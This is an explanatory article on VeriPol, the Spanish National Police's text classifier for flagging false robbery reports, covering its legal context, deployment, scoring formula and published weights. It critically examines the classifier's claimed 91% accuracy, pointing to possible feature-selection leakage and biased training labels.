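# Text classifiers that judge whether a police report is false: the evidence for their validity

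## What these classifiers are and where one was used

A false-report classifier is a program that uses the text of a police report to estimate the probability that the reported crime never happened. It analyzes only the wording, not other evidence such as camera footage or phone records. Its developers train it on old reports that someone has already labeled true or false, and it then scores new reports by how closely their wording resembles that of each group.

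The best documented of these programs is VeriPol, which Spain's National Police used between 2018 and 2024. It covered only bag snatching and robbery with violence or intimidation. In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) presented it as the first tool of its type and reported an accuracy of 91%. Its developers were three university researchers and Miguel Camacho-Collados, a mathematician who had worked as a police inspector in Granada.

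Camacho-Collados recalled in Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* that his team at his police station kept investigating robberies that turned out to be invented. Some of the people who reported them had lost something valuable and did not want to tell their family, while others wanted an insurance payout. A complaint legally obliges Spanish officers to investigate, so an invented one takes up working hours from the start. Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados add in *Applications of Data Science in Policing* that officers have to presume the complainant is truthful, so they follow the wrong line of inquiry and must begin again when the story proves false.

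False reports also do damage beyond the case itself. Police use their crime records to pursue other investigations, judge how dangerous an area is and make strategic decisions, and an undetected false report stays in those records as a real robbery. Finally, police representatives told the developers that knowing such a tool existed would discourage people from lying.

How useful the classifier was depends on what share of reports are false. The police believed the share was very high. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an outside study by a University of Valencia team, found the police's explanation for this belief unsatisfactory.

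### What counts as a false report

A police report is false if the complainant knows that the crime did not happen, and true if the crime did happen, whether or not the police ever solve it.

The Spanish Penal Code has two articles on lying complainants. Article 457 covers simulating a crime and carries a fine. It applies, for example, to a man who leaves his phone in a taxi and tells the police that two strangers on a motorbike took it at knifepoint. If he says that his neighbour took it, he has made a false accusation against a named person, which falls under article 456 and can carry a prison sentence. Article 456 also applies to a real robbery victim who knowingly names an innocent man as the robber. VeriPol was meant to detect invented robberies by unknown strangers, which fall under article 457. In 2018, Spanish courts convicted 2,060 people under article 457 and 502 under article 456,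 according to the official statistics that Martínez Garay reproduces.

Most people who invent a robbery by strangers now escape punishment, because Article 457 applies only if the false complaint led to court proceedings. Since a procedural reform in 2015, the police keep complaints with no known suspect on file and, with some exceptions, do not send them to a judge. The Supreme Court concluded in 2018 that there is no offence where no proceedings follow. So someone can file a false report, and even admit it, without being convicted. Here, a report is "false" if the robbery did not happen as described and the complainant knew that, whatever a court later decides.

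Two other kinds of report are easy to confuse with false ones. The first is an honest mistake, as when a passenger's purse falls under a seat on a crowded bus and she sincerely reports that somebody snatched it. No crime took place, but she has not lied, so her report is neither true nor false in the senses just given, and a classifier with two classes has no class for it. The second is a report that nobody can prove true or false. In the developers' data from 2015, more than 80% of robbery cases remained unsolved, which is unsurprising because robberies are quick and committed by strangers. An unsolved robbery may well have happened exactly as the victim described it. A report that exaggerates a real crime still counts as true. If a robbery victim adds a watch to the list of stolen items to claim more insurance, the report contains a lie, but the robbery took place.

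### VeriPol from 2015 to 2024

The developers built VeriPol from 1,122 robbery reports filed in Spain in 2015, of which 588 were labeled "false" and 534 "true". A label is the verdict attached to a past report so that developers can train and test a program with it.

In June 2017 the researchers tried VeriPol in working police stations, in four departments in the Murcia area (5 to 9 June) and six in the Málaga area (12 to 16 June). In each place, two officers with expertise in false reports installed the software, gave local staff a short course and supervised the trial. VeriPol scored every new robbery report and every robbery case from 2017 that was still open. In December 2017 the Spanish Police Foundation gave the research an award, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*.

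VeriPol launched nationally in October 2018. Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018), an announcement dated 26 October, described the tool as rolled out across all of Spain, but coverage was incomplete. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own police forces, and the Civil Guard, which shares policing duties with the National Police elsewhere, never had VeriPol in the years for which there is information. Two years after the launch, AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* cited Interior Ministry figures of about 240 National Police stations with access and roughly 84,000 complaints processed. Not every station with access used the program. In August 2020 a regional newspaper reported that the station in Vigo had gone two years without using it. Civio, a Spanish journalism organisation, asked the ministry for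 a list of stations but never received even a total.

Police use of VeriPol then fell from 49,702 complaints in 2019 to 3,762 in 2022, up to October. When Martínez Garay and her colleagues asked about the decline, the police acknowledged it and said they did not want to encourage use of a program that nobody had updated. The National Police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The ministry's stated reason was that the tool lacks validity in judicial proceedings. The public learned that the police had stopped using it only because Civio filed another request for information that December.

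### From complaint to percentage

A complainant tells an officer at the station what happened, and the officer writes it up in his or her own words. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says," one officer told AlgorithmWatch, adding that police style requires most sentences to begin with "that". If the complainant speaks another language, VeriPol receives a Spanish translation. The finished complaint goes into SIDENPOL, the National Police's system for handling reports. VeriPol takes the complaint from there as a PDF and extracts the descriptive passage.

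A different officer, from an investigation unit, then decides whether to run VeriPol by pressing a button on the screen. No protocol required either choice. If the officer presses the button, a percentage appears at once, and a figure close to 100 means that the report is probably false. The complaint continues to the investigators whatever the figure. A high figure may lead them to call the complainant back and go through the story again in more detail, but they may also do this on a hunch, without VeriPol. According to AlgorithmWatch, the police record a complaint as false only once the complainant admits that it was untrue.

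In daily use, VeriPol showed an estimated probability that a report was false, and the person who saw it had to interpret it. To test the program, the developers needed a yes-or-no answer, so they set a threshold of 50%. Any report with a higher estimated probability counted as flagged, meaning that the classifier marked it as probably false. All the usual measures of performance require such a threshold.

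### Counting right and wrong flags

A report is either true or false, and the classifier either flags it as false or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a station receives 200 robbery reports, and somebody knows for certain that 40 are false and 160 are true. (The numbers are invented, not estimates for VeriPol or Spain.) The classifier flags 48 of the 200 reports, as follows.

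| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The standard names for the four cells are confusing here because the classifier looks for false reports, so a "positive" is a report flagged as false. The 32 flagged false reports are "true positives". The 16 flagged true reports are "false positives", each from a robbery victim whom the software has marked as a probable liar. The 8 unflagged false reports are "false negatives", and the 144 unflagged true reports are "true negatives".

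Sensitivity is the share of false reports that the classifier flags, in this example 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of true reports that it does not flag, 144 of 160, or 90%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, here 16 of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are false, 32 of 48, or about 67%. Accuracy, the figure newspapers usually report, is the share of all reports that the classifier labels correctly, 176 of 200, or 88%.

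People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, and the difference matters a great deal to the complainant. The 16 victims in this example are one in ten of all honest complainants, which sounds tolerable, but one in three of the people an officer might call back because of a flag. An investigator handling a flagged report needs the second figure, which changes with the base rate (the share of all incoming reports that are false, 20% here) even if the software stays the same.

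Accuracy can also mislead when most reports are true. A program that labeled every report true would be right about all 160 true reports and wrong about the 40 false ones. Its accuracy would be 80%, only eight points below the classifier's, even though it couldn't detect a false report.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the station decides to act only on scores above 80%, and that 20 false reports and 4 true ones score that high. Precision rises to 83% and the false-positive rate drops to 2.5%, but sensitivity falls to 50%, so the station now misses half of the false reports. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to disbelieve a victim compared with believing a liar, and no calculation can settle that. The National Police told Martínez Garay and her colleagues that they would rather accept some false reports as true than treat a true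 one as false and leave a real victim without protection.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as the probability that a report is false, and using it that way. VeriPol's validity therefore depends on how its percentage is used, because evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

Ranking reports by score is the least demanding use of a classifier. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues suggested that officers might do better to set priorities this way than to sort reports into true and false. Ranking requires only that false reports tend to score higher than true ones, so the order would be right even if the percentages were all far too high.

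Taking the number at face value requires more. About 70% of the reports that score near 70% should be false, both among the reports used to build the program and among those a police station receives this year. Calling a complainant back because of a high score requires decent precision at the score that triggers the call. It also requires some thought about how the interview is conducted, because an accusation may do an honest victim a lot of harm, while a careful conversation does little.

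Dropping an investigation or removing a report from the crime statistics requires even greater accuracy. If the imaginary station had deleted every flagged report, it would have removed 32 false reports and 16 real robberies from its records. Under the rule about admissions, VeriPol's users were not supposed to do this. Martínez Garay, who studied VeriPol and two other Spanish risk tools, argues that a tool accurate enough for a decision in someone's favour may not be accurate enough for one that restricts that person's rights.

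Deterrence differs from the other purposes because it does not require the classifier to work. Publicity could discourage would-be fraudsters from filing false reports even if the program produced random numbers, as long as they believed it could detect lies. Even a proven fall in false reports after the launch would therefore be poor evidence that a score of 90% on a particular complaint means what it appears to mean.

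## How VeriPol scores a report and what its 91% accuracy measures

VeriPol converts a report into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products and turns the sum into a probability. The weights come from the 1,122 labeled reports of 2015. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues published the procedure and the weights, so anyone can work out by hand how a particular word changes a score. They explain less clearly how they tested the choice of words, and the meaning of the 91% accuracy figure depends on that.

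### Turning the text into numbers

The program first puts the text in lower case, splits it into words and punctuation marks, and reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "robbed" and "robbing" both become "rob". It also drops very common function words such as "the" and "and".

The developers added the names of Spanish provinces and regions to the list of words the program ignores. Some police departments had uncovered far more false reports than others, and experts attributed this to officers' skill and priorities rather than to differences in how often people lied. If the program had counted these names, a complaint could have scored higher just for mentioning a province whose detectives were good at exposing false reports. The program still counts some words that describe groups of people, including "Chinese" and an adjective the developers translate as "brunette/dark-skinned",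 both of which lower the score.

The developers also removed personal information and details such as the date and location from the training reports. Martínez Garay and her colleagues could not find out whether VeriPol did the same with new complaints. As far as they knew, it processed the officer's text unedited, so the reports it scored in police stations may have differed from those in the test.

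Next, the program counts how often each lemma occurs. It makes 79 further counts, which cover grammatical categories (negations, articles, types of pronoun and so on) and the length of the report in words, lemmas and sentences. Every count then enters the model in four versions:

- the plain count
- a yes-or-no version, which is 1 if the item occurs at all and 0 if it does not
- the natural logarithm of the count, so that going from one mention to two matters as much as going from four to eight
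- a ratio, which for a word is its count divided by that word's total number of occurrences, and for the 79 further counts is the count divided by the length of the report

A vocabulary of N lemmas therefore produces 4N + 316 candidate variables for each report. The developers do not give N, but 1,000 lemmas would produce 4,316 variables, almost four times the number of reports in the corpus.

Anyone rebuilding the program would have to guess at two details. The developers do not explain what value they gave to absent words, whose ratio is zero and therefore has no logarithm. They also treat a word's ratio as a share of the report's length when they discuss their results, which does not match their definition.

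### Choosing the variables and setting the weights

The developers then shortened the list by discarding every word that appeared in 1% of the 1,122 reports or fewer, which is at most 11 reports. If a word occurs in only four reports, all four could easily be false by chance, which would make the word look like a perfect sign of lying. The developers also discarded words that appeared in nearly every report with a count that hardly varied.

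A method called LASSO made the main selection. LASSO looks for weights that fit the labels well, but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes:

misfit + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃| + …)

Each b is the weight of one variable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Shrinking a weight by 0.01 reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the weight is large or already close to zero. The weight of a variable that contributes little to the fit therefore shrinks to zero, and the variable drops out of the model. The developers tried 100 values of λ and kept the variables with non-zero weights in the most accurate model.

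They then set the final weights with ridge logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, and "ridge" refers to a second kind of penalty:

misfit + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + …)

Ridge squares the weights, so large weights add far more to the penalty than small ones. It therefore keeps every variable but limits each one's influence. This is useful when many variables overlap, as words in police reports do. The developers again tried 100 penalties and chose the most accurate result.

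To score a report, the program calculates

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where each x is a variable from the report, b₀ is a constant called the intercept, and p is the estimated probability that the report is false. If z is zero, p is exactly 50%. Positive weights push p up and negative weights push it down.

### A worked example

The published intercept is 0.1513. Among the words scored only as present or absent, three of the strongest are "day" (0.4825), "lawyer" (0.4307) and "bus" (−0.5166). For a report in which every other variable is zero, the formula gives the following results.

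| Words in the report | z | Estimated probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.1513 | 53.8% |
| "day" | 0.6338 | 65.3% |
| "day" and "lawyer" | 1.0645 | 74.4% |
| "day", "lawyer" and "bus" | 0.5479 | 63.4% |
| "bus" | −0.3653 | 41.0% |

A second mention of "bus" would change nothing, because the variable only registers whether the word is there.

Because the intercept is positive, an empty report gets 54% (first row), just over the 50% threshold, and the program would flag it. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues mistakenly write that the intercept makes all reports start out as presumably true. The error has little practical importance, because every real complaint contains nouns and sentences, which have their own weights. The intercept therefore does not amount to a presumption in either direction.

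The paper's table of weights lists 130 variables, of which 57 raise the score and 73 lower it. Words about phones, insurance and cash tend to raise it, as do negations and short sentences. Descriptions of the attacker ("beard", "hair", "thin") and verbs for a struggle ("to grab", "to shout") tend to lower it. The developers' comments do not always match the weights. For example, they list "Grand", from the phone name Samsung Galaxy Grand, among the signs of a false report, although the word's weight of −0.3657 lowers the score.

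Some weights are much larger in magnitude than those in the example, such as the −72.3 for "even", which applies to a ratio. If the ratio is a share of the report's length, one "even" in a 400-word report lowers the sum by only 0.18, about a third of the effect of "bus".

A police officer told AlgorithmWatch that the word "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to class a report as true. "Pocketknife" is not among the 130 published variables. "Bus" has the largest weight of any yes-or-no word, and it can move the probability by at most 13 percentage points, enough to change the verdict only on a report already close to the threshold. The officer may still have described a real effect, because the weights the police were using may no longer have matched the published ones. According to Martínez Garay, the police added about a thousand newer reports during the first year of national use.

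### The test on 1,122 reports

A model nearly always does well on the cases used to fit it, so the developers used leave-one-out cross-validation to test it on reports excluded from the fitting. They set one report aside, fitted the model to the other 1,121, scored the excluded report and compared the result with that report's label. They repeated this for every report in the corpus and counted the results at a threshold of 50%.

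| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 545 | 52 | 597 |
| Not flagged | 43 | 482 | 525 |
| Total | 588 | 534 | 1,122 |

VeriPol agreed with the label on 1,027 of the 1,122 reports, an accuracy of 91.5%. Calling every report false would have been right 52.4% of the time. VeriPol's sensitivity was 92.7% and its specificity 90.3%. It flagged 52 of the 534 reports labelled true as false, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. The paper gives this rate as 9.54%, which is 52 divided by 545, the number of correct flags, and is probably a slip.

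The developers also report an "area under the curve" of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen false report would score higher than a randomly chosen true one 97% of the time. This measures how well VeriPol ranks reports, whatever the threshold. Most scores were close to 0 or 100%, but the true reports that VeriPol wrongly flagged mostly scored near 50%, so a somewhat higher threshold would have cleared many of them. The developers did not publish a check on whether the percentages were accurate as probabilities, for example whether about 80% of the reports that scored 80% were false.

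Three other standard methods, given the same selected variables, scored lower. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, reached 90.3%, too close to VeriPol's result to count as different. A random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees, reached 85.2%, and naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence, reached 82.5%. The developers preferred ridge regression partly because people can read its weights.

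The 95% confidence interval for the 91.5% accuracy is 89.8% to 93.1%. It accounts only for chance variation in which reports entered the corpus, not for errors in the labels. An experienced officer labelled the reports and set aside many that he could not classify with confidence. Police stations have to deal with those uncertain reports too, and they do not receive true and false reports in the nearly equal numbers found in the corpus.

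In April 2019 the chief commissioner in charge of VeriPol told the press that its success rate had risen to 96%. When Martínez Garay and her colleagues later asked about its performance, they learned that nobody had carried out new studies and that the police did not know whether the original accuracy had been maintained in daily use.

### The comparison with two officers

The developers took 659 reports from the corpus, removed the labels, shuffled the order, and gave them to two police officers. The officers marked each report true or false and rated how certain they were. VeriPol's figures for the same reports again come from leave-one-out testing.

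| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 76.0% | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Second officer | 72.6% | 96.8% | 38.8% |
| VeriPol | 92.7% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues concluded that VeriPol detects patterns that even an expert's eye misses. The gap between the model and the officers is certainly too wide to be chance. But the model had been fitted to hundreds of other labeled reports from the same corpus, while the officers had no labeled examples from it to learn from. The model could therefore use any regularity in how the collection was put together, including the labeling officer's habits, that the officers had no way to see.

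The officers were also doing an unfamiliar task. Investigators who doubt a complaint can normally call the person back, ask about the route home or the phone contract, and look for a camera. Here they had only a page written by another officer. Their results are some evidence of how well two officers judge text alone, but tell us very little about how well officers detect false reports.

Much of the gap comes from the officers calling too many reports false. The percentages imply that the first officer called about 65% of the reports false and the second about 82%, when the true share was 58%. The developers point out that anyone can achieve high sensitivity by calling most reports false. They do not mention whether the officers knew roughly how many false reports to expect, information the model had from the labels. A fairer comparison would have let the officers study a few hundred labeled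 reports and then tested both them and the model on complaints from a different year.

The paper describes the 659 reports as a random subsample, but they were probably not drawn at random from the final 1,122. VeriPol's percentages fit only one split of the 659, 383 false and 276 true. A random draw from this corpus would contain about 345 false reports on average, and the chance of drawing 383 or more is below one in 100,000. The officers may have sorted the reports before the corpus was complete.

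AlgorithmWatch appears to have taken its description of VeriPol's errors from this comparison and swapped the two rates. It reported that VeriPol labels 5 in 100 true complaints as false and 11 in 100 false complaints as true. In the developers' figures for the 659 reports, VeriPol flagged 11.2% of the true reports as false and missed 4.4% of the false ones. The swap makes VeriPol look better by roughly halving the share of honest victims who come under suspicion.

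### How choosing words can inflate accuracy

Leave-one-out testing gives a fair result only if, each time the developers set a report aside, they repeat every step that uses the labels. LASSO uses the labels to select the model's words. If the developers ran it once on all 1,122 reports and did the leave-one-out test afterwards, each "unseen" report had already influenced which words the model would count.

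Machine-learning researchers call this kind of contamination leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) examines it as a source of exaggerated claims in sciences that use machine learning. Their survey found that leakage affects hundreds of papers in 17 fields, according to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for such research.

Using the whole corpus to choose which words a model relies on can inflate its measured accuracy. If the 1,122 reports were labelled by coin toss, a few of the thousands of words in them would still happen to be more common in the reports labelled "heads". If the researcher picks those words using the whole corpus, the coincidences hold in the test reports as well as the training reports, because both were used to pick the words. The model then appears to predict coin tosses. If the researcher picks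 the words afresh for each test, leaving out the report being tested, the coincidences do not carry over to that report and accuracy stays near 50%.

Teachers demonstrate this in class. In *Hands-on training about overfitting*, students shuffle the labels of a dataset in which 60% of cases belong to the larger class. Logistic regression then scores about 80% if they select variables before cross-validating, but 62% if they use all the variables. *Molecular signatures from omics data*, a review of tests based on gene and protein measurements, warns that selecting variables before cross-validating can even produce perfect scores on random labels.

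The bias grows with the number of variables available to choose from. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports a simulation with 50 cases of pure noise, divided into two arbitrary groups. The researchers picked the ten variables that best separated the groups, using pools of 20 to 100 variables. When they included the validation cases in the selection, the groups falsely appeared to differ in those cases too, and the difference grew with the size of the pool. A similar effect appears in real data. *Application of high-dimensional feature selection* reports a study that predicted height and other traits from genes, in which including the validation data in the selection raised accuracy to as much as twice the theoretical maximum.

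There is a reasonable argument that this overestimate is small for VeriPol. *Applications of Machine Learning in Human Microbiome Studies*, a review that covers common errors in such work, states that the overestimate should be unnoticeable in large samples with balanced classes. VeriPol's corpus is well balanced, and its 1,122 reports far outnumber the 50 cases in the noise simulation.

Whether 1,122 reports is a large corpus depends on how many variables the developers were choosing from. If they started with 1,000 independent variables unrelated to the labels, kept the 160 that correlated best with the labels across all the reports, and weighted each by its correlation, leave-one-out testing would show an accuracy of roughly 70%, when the correct figure is 50%. With 4,000 such variables, it would show about 78%. A corpus of this size therefore offers little protection against inflated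 accuracy if the variables were selected before the test reports were held out. This rough calculation does not estimate how much VeriPol's 91% might be inflated, because chance correlations can add less to the accuracy when true and false reports really differ.

### Whether it happened to VeriPol

The developers write that they used leave-one-out testing to evaluate the methods "combined with the feature selection procedure described". This could mean that they repeated the feature selection 1,122 times, once for each test, or that they selected the features once and then tested the methods with those features.

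Two settings reported elsewhere in the paper are weak evidence that the developers selected the variables only once. For the support vector machine, they set a parameter to one divided by the number of selected variables and give its value as 0.00625, which implies 160 variables. For the random forest, they set a parameter to a third of the number of selected variables, rounded down, and give its value as 53, which is also consistent with 160. If they had repeated the selection for each report, the number of variables would probably have varied between rounds. But they may have repeated it and quoted the settings from a run on the full corpus. The figure of 160 is also hard to reconcile with the published table, which has only 130 weights, because ridge regression does not remove any variables.

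The results on other people's data are more suspicious. The developers applied their method to several collections of genuine and fake opinions and beat the earlier results every time, often by a wide margin. On 800 hotel reviews they reached 97.5%. The team that built the collection had reached 89.8% with a support vector machine that used word pairs and psychological word categories. The developers' own support vector machine, which used single words and grammar counts, reached 96.9%, so the error rate fell from about 10% to 3% with the same type of classifier. Better variables or leakage might explain the improvement.

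The widest gap in the paper, 98% against 65% on reviews of doctors, is partly an artefact of the comparison. The 65% comes from *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Li, Ott and colleagues, 2014), which tested a model trained on hotel reviews to see whether signs of deception carry over from one subject to another. Li and colleagues' 66% on hotels comes from a three-way task, in which the model had to tell reviews by genuine customers from those by hotel employees and those by paid online writers. The developers compared these figures with their own results from a two-way test on a single subject. Li and colleagues also had results for that easier task, in which the model only had to tell genuine customers from paid writers.

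| Reviews | VeriPol's method | Earlier figure that the developers cite | Li and colleagues, two-way test on one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 93% | 66.4% | 81.8% |
| Restaurants | 94% | 76.5% | 81.7% |
| Doctors | 98% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The fairer comparison still leaves gaps of 11 to 24 points, but the data may not have been the same either. Li and colleagues list 400 genuine restaurant reviews and 320 fake ones, 120 of which were written by restaurant employees. The developers describe 520 genuine and 200 fake. Both sets total 720, and the developers' has exactly 120 more genuine reviews, so they may have counted the employees' fake reviews as genuine. They mention only genuine doctor reviews. If that is accurate, the classifier had no fake doctor reviews to distinguish from the genuine ones.

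Two of the other results are evidence against serious leakage. Leakage should inflate accuracy most in small collections, and the three smallest here have 200 short opinions each. The method scored 90% on opinions about a best friend, up from an earlier result of 77%, but only 73% on the death penalty (up from 67%) and 80% on abortion (up from 70%). If leakage alone could produce high accuracy, it should have done so on all three. LASSO may have kept very few words in the two weaker cases, which would limit the inflation, but the developers do not report how many it kept.

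The comparison with the police officers gives another small hint of leakage. The developers write that they ran the leave-one-out test "on the same subsample". If this means that they refitted the model to the 659 reports alone, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7% with 41% fewer reports. Training on less data normally makes predictions slightly worse, while leakage gets stronger as the sample shrinks. However, the confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could easily be chance.

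The evidence is grounds for suspecting that the developers selected only once, but it doesn't prove it. If they did, their 91% is too high by an amount that nobody can calculate from the published figures. Real differences in wording between the two groups could still account for most of the accuracy.

### Other ways the test could have been too easy

The developers used accuracy to choose among 100 penalties for LASSO and another 100 for ridge regression. If they then reported the winner's accuracy on the same reports, the figure is inflated by chance. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) traces the warning about this practice to Varma and Simon, who recommend tuning the model separately in each round of testing, without using that round's test cases. The effect on VeriPol was probably small, because neighbouring penalties give almost identical models and the margin of error in a test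 on 1,122 reports is under two percentage points.

Removing rare words should matter even less, since it doesn't use the labels. Specialists disagree about whether such steps are entirely safe. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, a study of medical imaging, left steps that do not use the outcome outside its cross-validation because they were expected to have little effect. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which such steps, including grouping rare categories, biased the results, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards.

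Similarity between reports is a more serious concern, and repeating the selection would not fix it. *REFORMS* advises medical researchers to keep all samples from one patient on the same side of the split, so that a model cannot succeed by recognising the patient. Police reports are grouped in a similar way, because one officer writes many of them and colleagues at a station share stock phrases. In 2015 a single department proved 154 reports false, equal to about a quarter of the false reports in the corpus, though the developers do not say how many of the 154 they used. When leave-one-out testing sets aside one report from a busy department, the department's other reports stay in the training data. If most of them are false, the model can do well by learning that department's way of writing.

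Deleting the names of provinces would not prevent this, because stock phrases also reach the model. The word "disregard", which raises the score, comes from a standard sentence warning complainants about the consequences of lying. The developers attribute its weight to report length, since false reports tended to be shorter and a fixed sentence makes up a larger share of a short report. They don't explain "lawyer", the second-strongest yes-or-no sign of a false report. If the word belongs to a formula that only some stations use, it identifies the station and has nothing to do with lying. Holding out all of a station's reports for testing, one station at a time, instead of holding out single reports, would show how much of the accuracy depends on such habits.

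### What a rerun would need

Someone with the 1,122 reports and their labels could settle the question about word selection with modest computing power. They would repeat the whole procedure, including LASSO, each time they set a report aside, and compare the resulting accuracy with the original 91.5%. They could also shuffle the labels and run the developers' original procedure unchanged. An accuracy near 50% would rule out this kind of leakage, and one well above 50% would confirm it.

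No outside team seems to have published such a rerun. A footnote in the 2018 paper says the data are publicly available on a university web page, but Martínez Garay and her colleagues found no public data to analyse. They list only two publications about VeriPol, both by its developers. They reprinted the accuracy figures and accepted them as calculated, but criticised the training reports and the fact that officers, not complainants, write the text.

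## What the labels "true" and "false" record

José Camacho-Collados, one of VeriPol's developers, told Digital Trends that the training reports were "known to be true or false". Such knowledge is rare for street robberies. If a man reports that a stranger took his phone at knifepoint, usually only he and the stranger, if there was one, know whether it happened. The missing phone doesn't settle the question. Detectives can sometimes prove a robbery by catching the robber with the phone or finding camera footage. Proving that no robbery took place is harder, because a real robbery may also leave no known witnesses or footage.

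The police therefore rely on substitutes for the truth. They treat a report as true if other evidence supports it, and as false if the complainant admits inventing it. Most reports have neither supporting evidence nor an admission. According to Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, the Spanish police proved 3.98% of robbery reports false in 2015 and did not close 81.25% of robbery cases. If the proven false reports count as closed cases, the police closed at most about 15% of reports as real robberies.

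### Two accounts of the labelling

According to the 2018 paper, the officer who labelled the reports had long experience in interrogation and lie detection and spent two years on the task. He received the reports in random order, alternating between potentially true and potentially false ones, which kept the two classes nearly equal in size. The developers write that his work ensured accurate labels, but they do not explain what evidence he had besides the text, how many uncertain reports he left out, or whether anyone checked his decisions.

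Martínez Garay and her colleagues, who interviewed police staff about VeriPol, write that all the reports came from closed and verified cases. They say the police had proof that the robbery had happened for the true reports, and proof of falsity, in particular the complainant's admission, for the false ones. They also mention the expert officer, and evidently saw no conflict between the two accounts.

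The case files and the officer may both have contributed to the labels, with the files supplying candidates and the officer confirming them. Somebody must have roughly sorted the reports before he saw them, because they alternated between true and false. If the case files determined the final labels, the labels record what the police managed to prove. If the officer's reading of the text determined them, they record one man's opinion, and the 91% accuracy measures how well the program reproduces his judgments.

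Two officers later judged 659 of these reports from the text alone, and they agreed with the labels only about three-quarters of the time. The labelling officer may have had information that they lacked, or he may have had his own way of judging. It seems more likely that he had information from the case files, since the police record a complaint as false only after an admission.

Sheila Queralt, a forensic linguist in Barcelona, told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol had merely turned human uncertainty into machine uncertainty. That criticism is a little harsh if the labels came from closed files, since a captured robber or a signed admission is better evidence than an expert's hunch. The more serious problem is that the cases police close are not typical of all cases.

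### Why the "true" class may contain mostly solvable robberies

The argument has five steps.

1. Many of the unclosed cases must have been real robberies. Even if 57% of all reports were false, as the developers roughly estimated, there would still be almost two unproven real robberies for every proven one.
2. A report could enter the "true" class only if there was evidence that the robbery had happened.
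3. Such evidence is easier to find when the victim saw the robber's face, a witness was present or a doctor recorded an injury. The developers publish no figures on this, but a detective with a description and a witness plainly has more to work with.
4. The "true" class therefore contains a larger share of robberies with a visible robber, a witness or an injury than real robberies do in general.
5. False reports did not have to meet this condition. A model can therefore tell the two classes apart partly by recognising robberies that the police could solve, whatever liars do.

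A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose robbers attack 1,000 people, 500 from the front and 500 from behind. The police prove 30% of the robberies from the front, where the victim saw the robber's face, and 5% of those from behind. The "true" class then contains 150 reports of attacks from the front and 25 of attacks from behind, so 14% describe an attack from behind. Suppose also that half of false reports describe an attack from behind, the same proportion as in real robberies.

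In a corpus with equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels, 78% of the reports describing an attack from behind would be labelled "false". The word "behind" would look like a strong sign of lying, although in this example it is unrelated to it. Of the 825 victims whose robberies the police could not prove, 475 would have "behind" in their reports.

Cross-validation cannot reveal this problem, because the held-out reports went through the same selection as the rest. The officer's decision to drop uncertain reports probably made the problem worse, because he would have struggled to confirm a real robbery with no witness and no description of the robber.

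The selection also means that VeriPol's false-positive rate of 9.7% applies only to victims whose robberies the police could prove. The rate among the larger group of victims without proof is unknown, and if the argument is right, it is higher.

### Four words that fit both explanations

The developers explain the model's word weights in terms of how liars behave. Their explanations of four words can be compared with what the same words would mean to a detective investigating a real robbery.

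| Word | Effect on the score | The developers' explanation | Effect on proving a real robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "behind" | Raises it | The complainant claims not to have seen the attacker, and vagueness is typical of false reports | The police have no description |
| "helmet" | Raises it | As for "behind" | The robber's face was hidden |
| "doctor" | Lowers it | The victim received medical care | There is a record of the injury |
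| "friend" | Lowers it | The victim reported a witness | A second person can confirm the story |

All four words affect the score in the direction that the selection argument predicts. So do others, such as "plate" (a vehicle's number plate), which lowers it. The developers also list negative sentences typical of false reports, such as that the complainant could not recognise anyone or did not go to a medical facility, and note that the positive versions are typical of true reports. These sentences would separate solvable from unsolvable robberies very well. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported researchers' warning that VeriPol can easily flag a true report as false when the robber came from behind or wore a mask.

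The best reply is that liars avoid details that the police can check. Someone who invents a visit to the doctor may have to produce the paperwork, and someone who invents a witness has to find a friend willing to lie to the police. An invented attacker who wore a helmet and came from behind needs no description and can never be found. On this view, the words "behind" and "helmet" are common in false reports because these details are convenient for liars. The developers similarly conclude that people who file false reports cannot give precise information, recognise the attacker or produce witnesses.

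Other words in the model support this reply. "Insurance", "policy" and "contract" raise the score, and an insurance policy gives people a motive for lying but does not make a real robbery harder to prove. Euro Weekly News' *National Police charge 40 people for simulating crimes in Palma* (2019) describes people who had generally lost a valuable item, often an expensive phone, or had it stolen without violence. They reported a violent robbery after finding out that their insurance covered only violent theft.

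Such a complainant can describe the phone accurately, having owned it, and only has to invent the attack. This would explain why the developers found that false reports contain a lot about the stolen property and little about the struggle. Much of a "false" report may therefore be true, including the phone, the place and even the theft.

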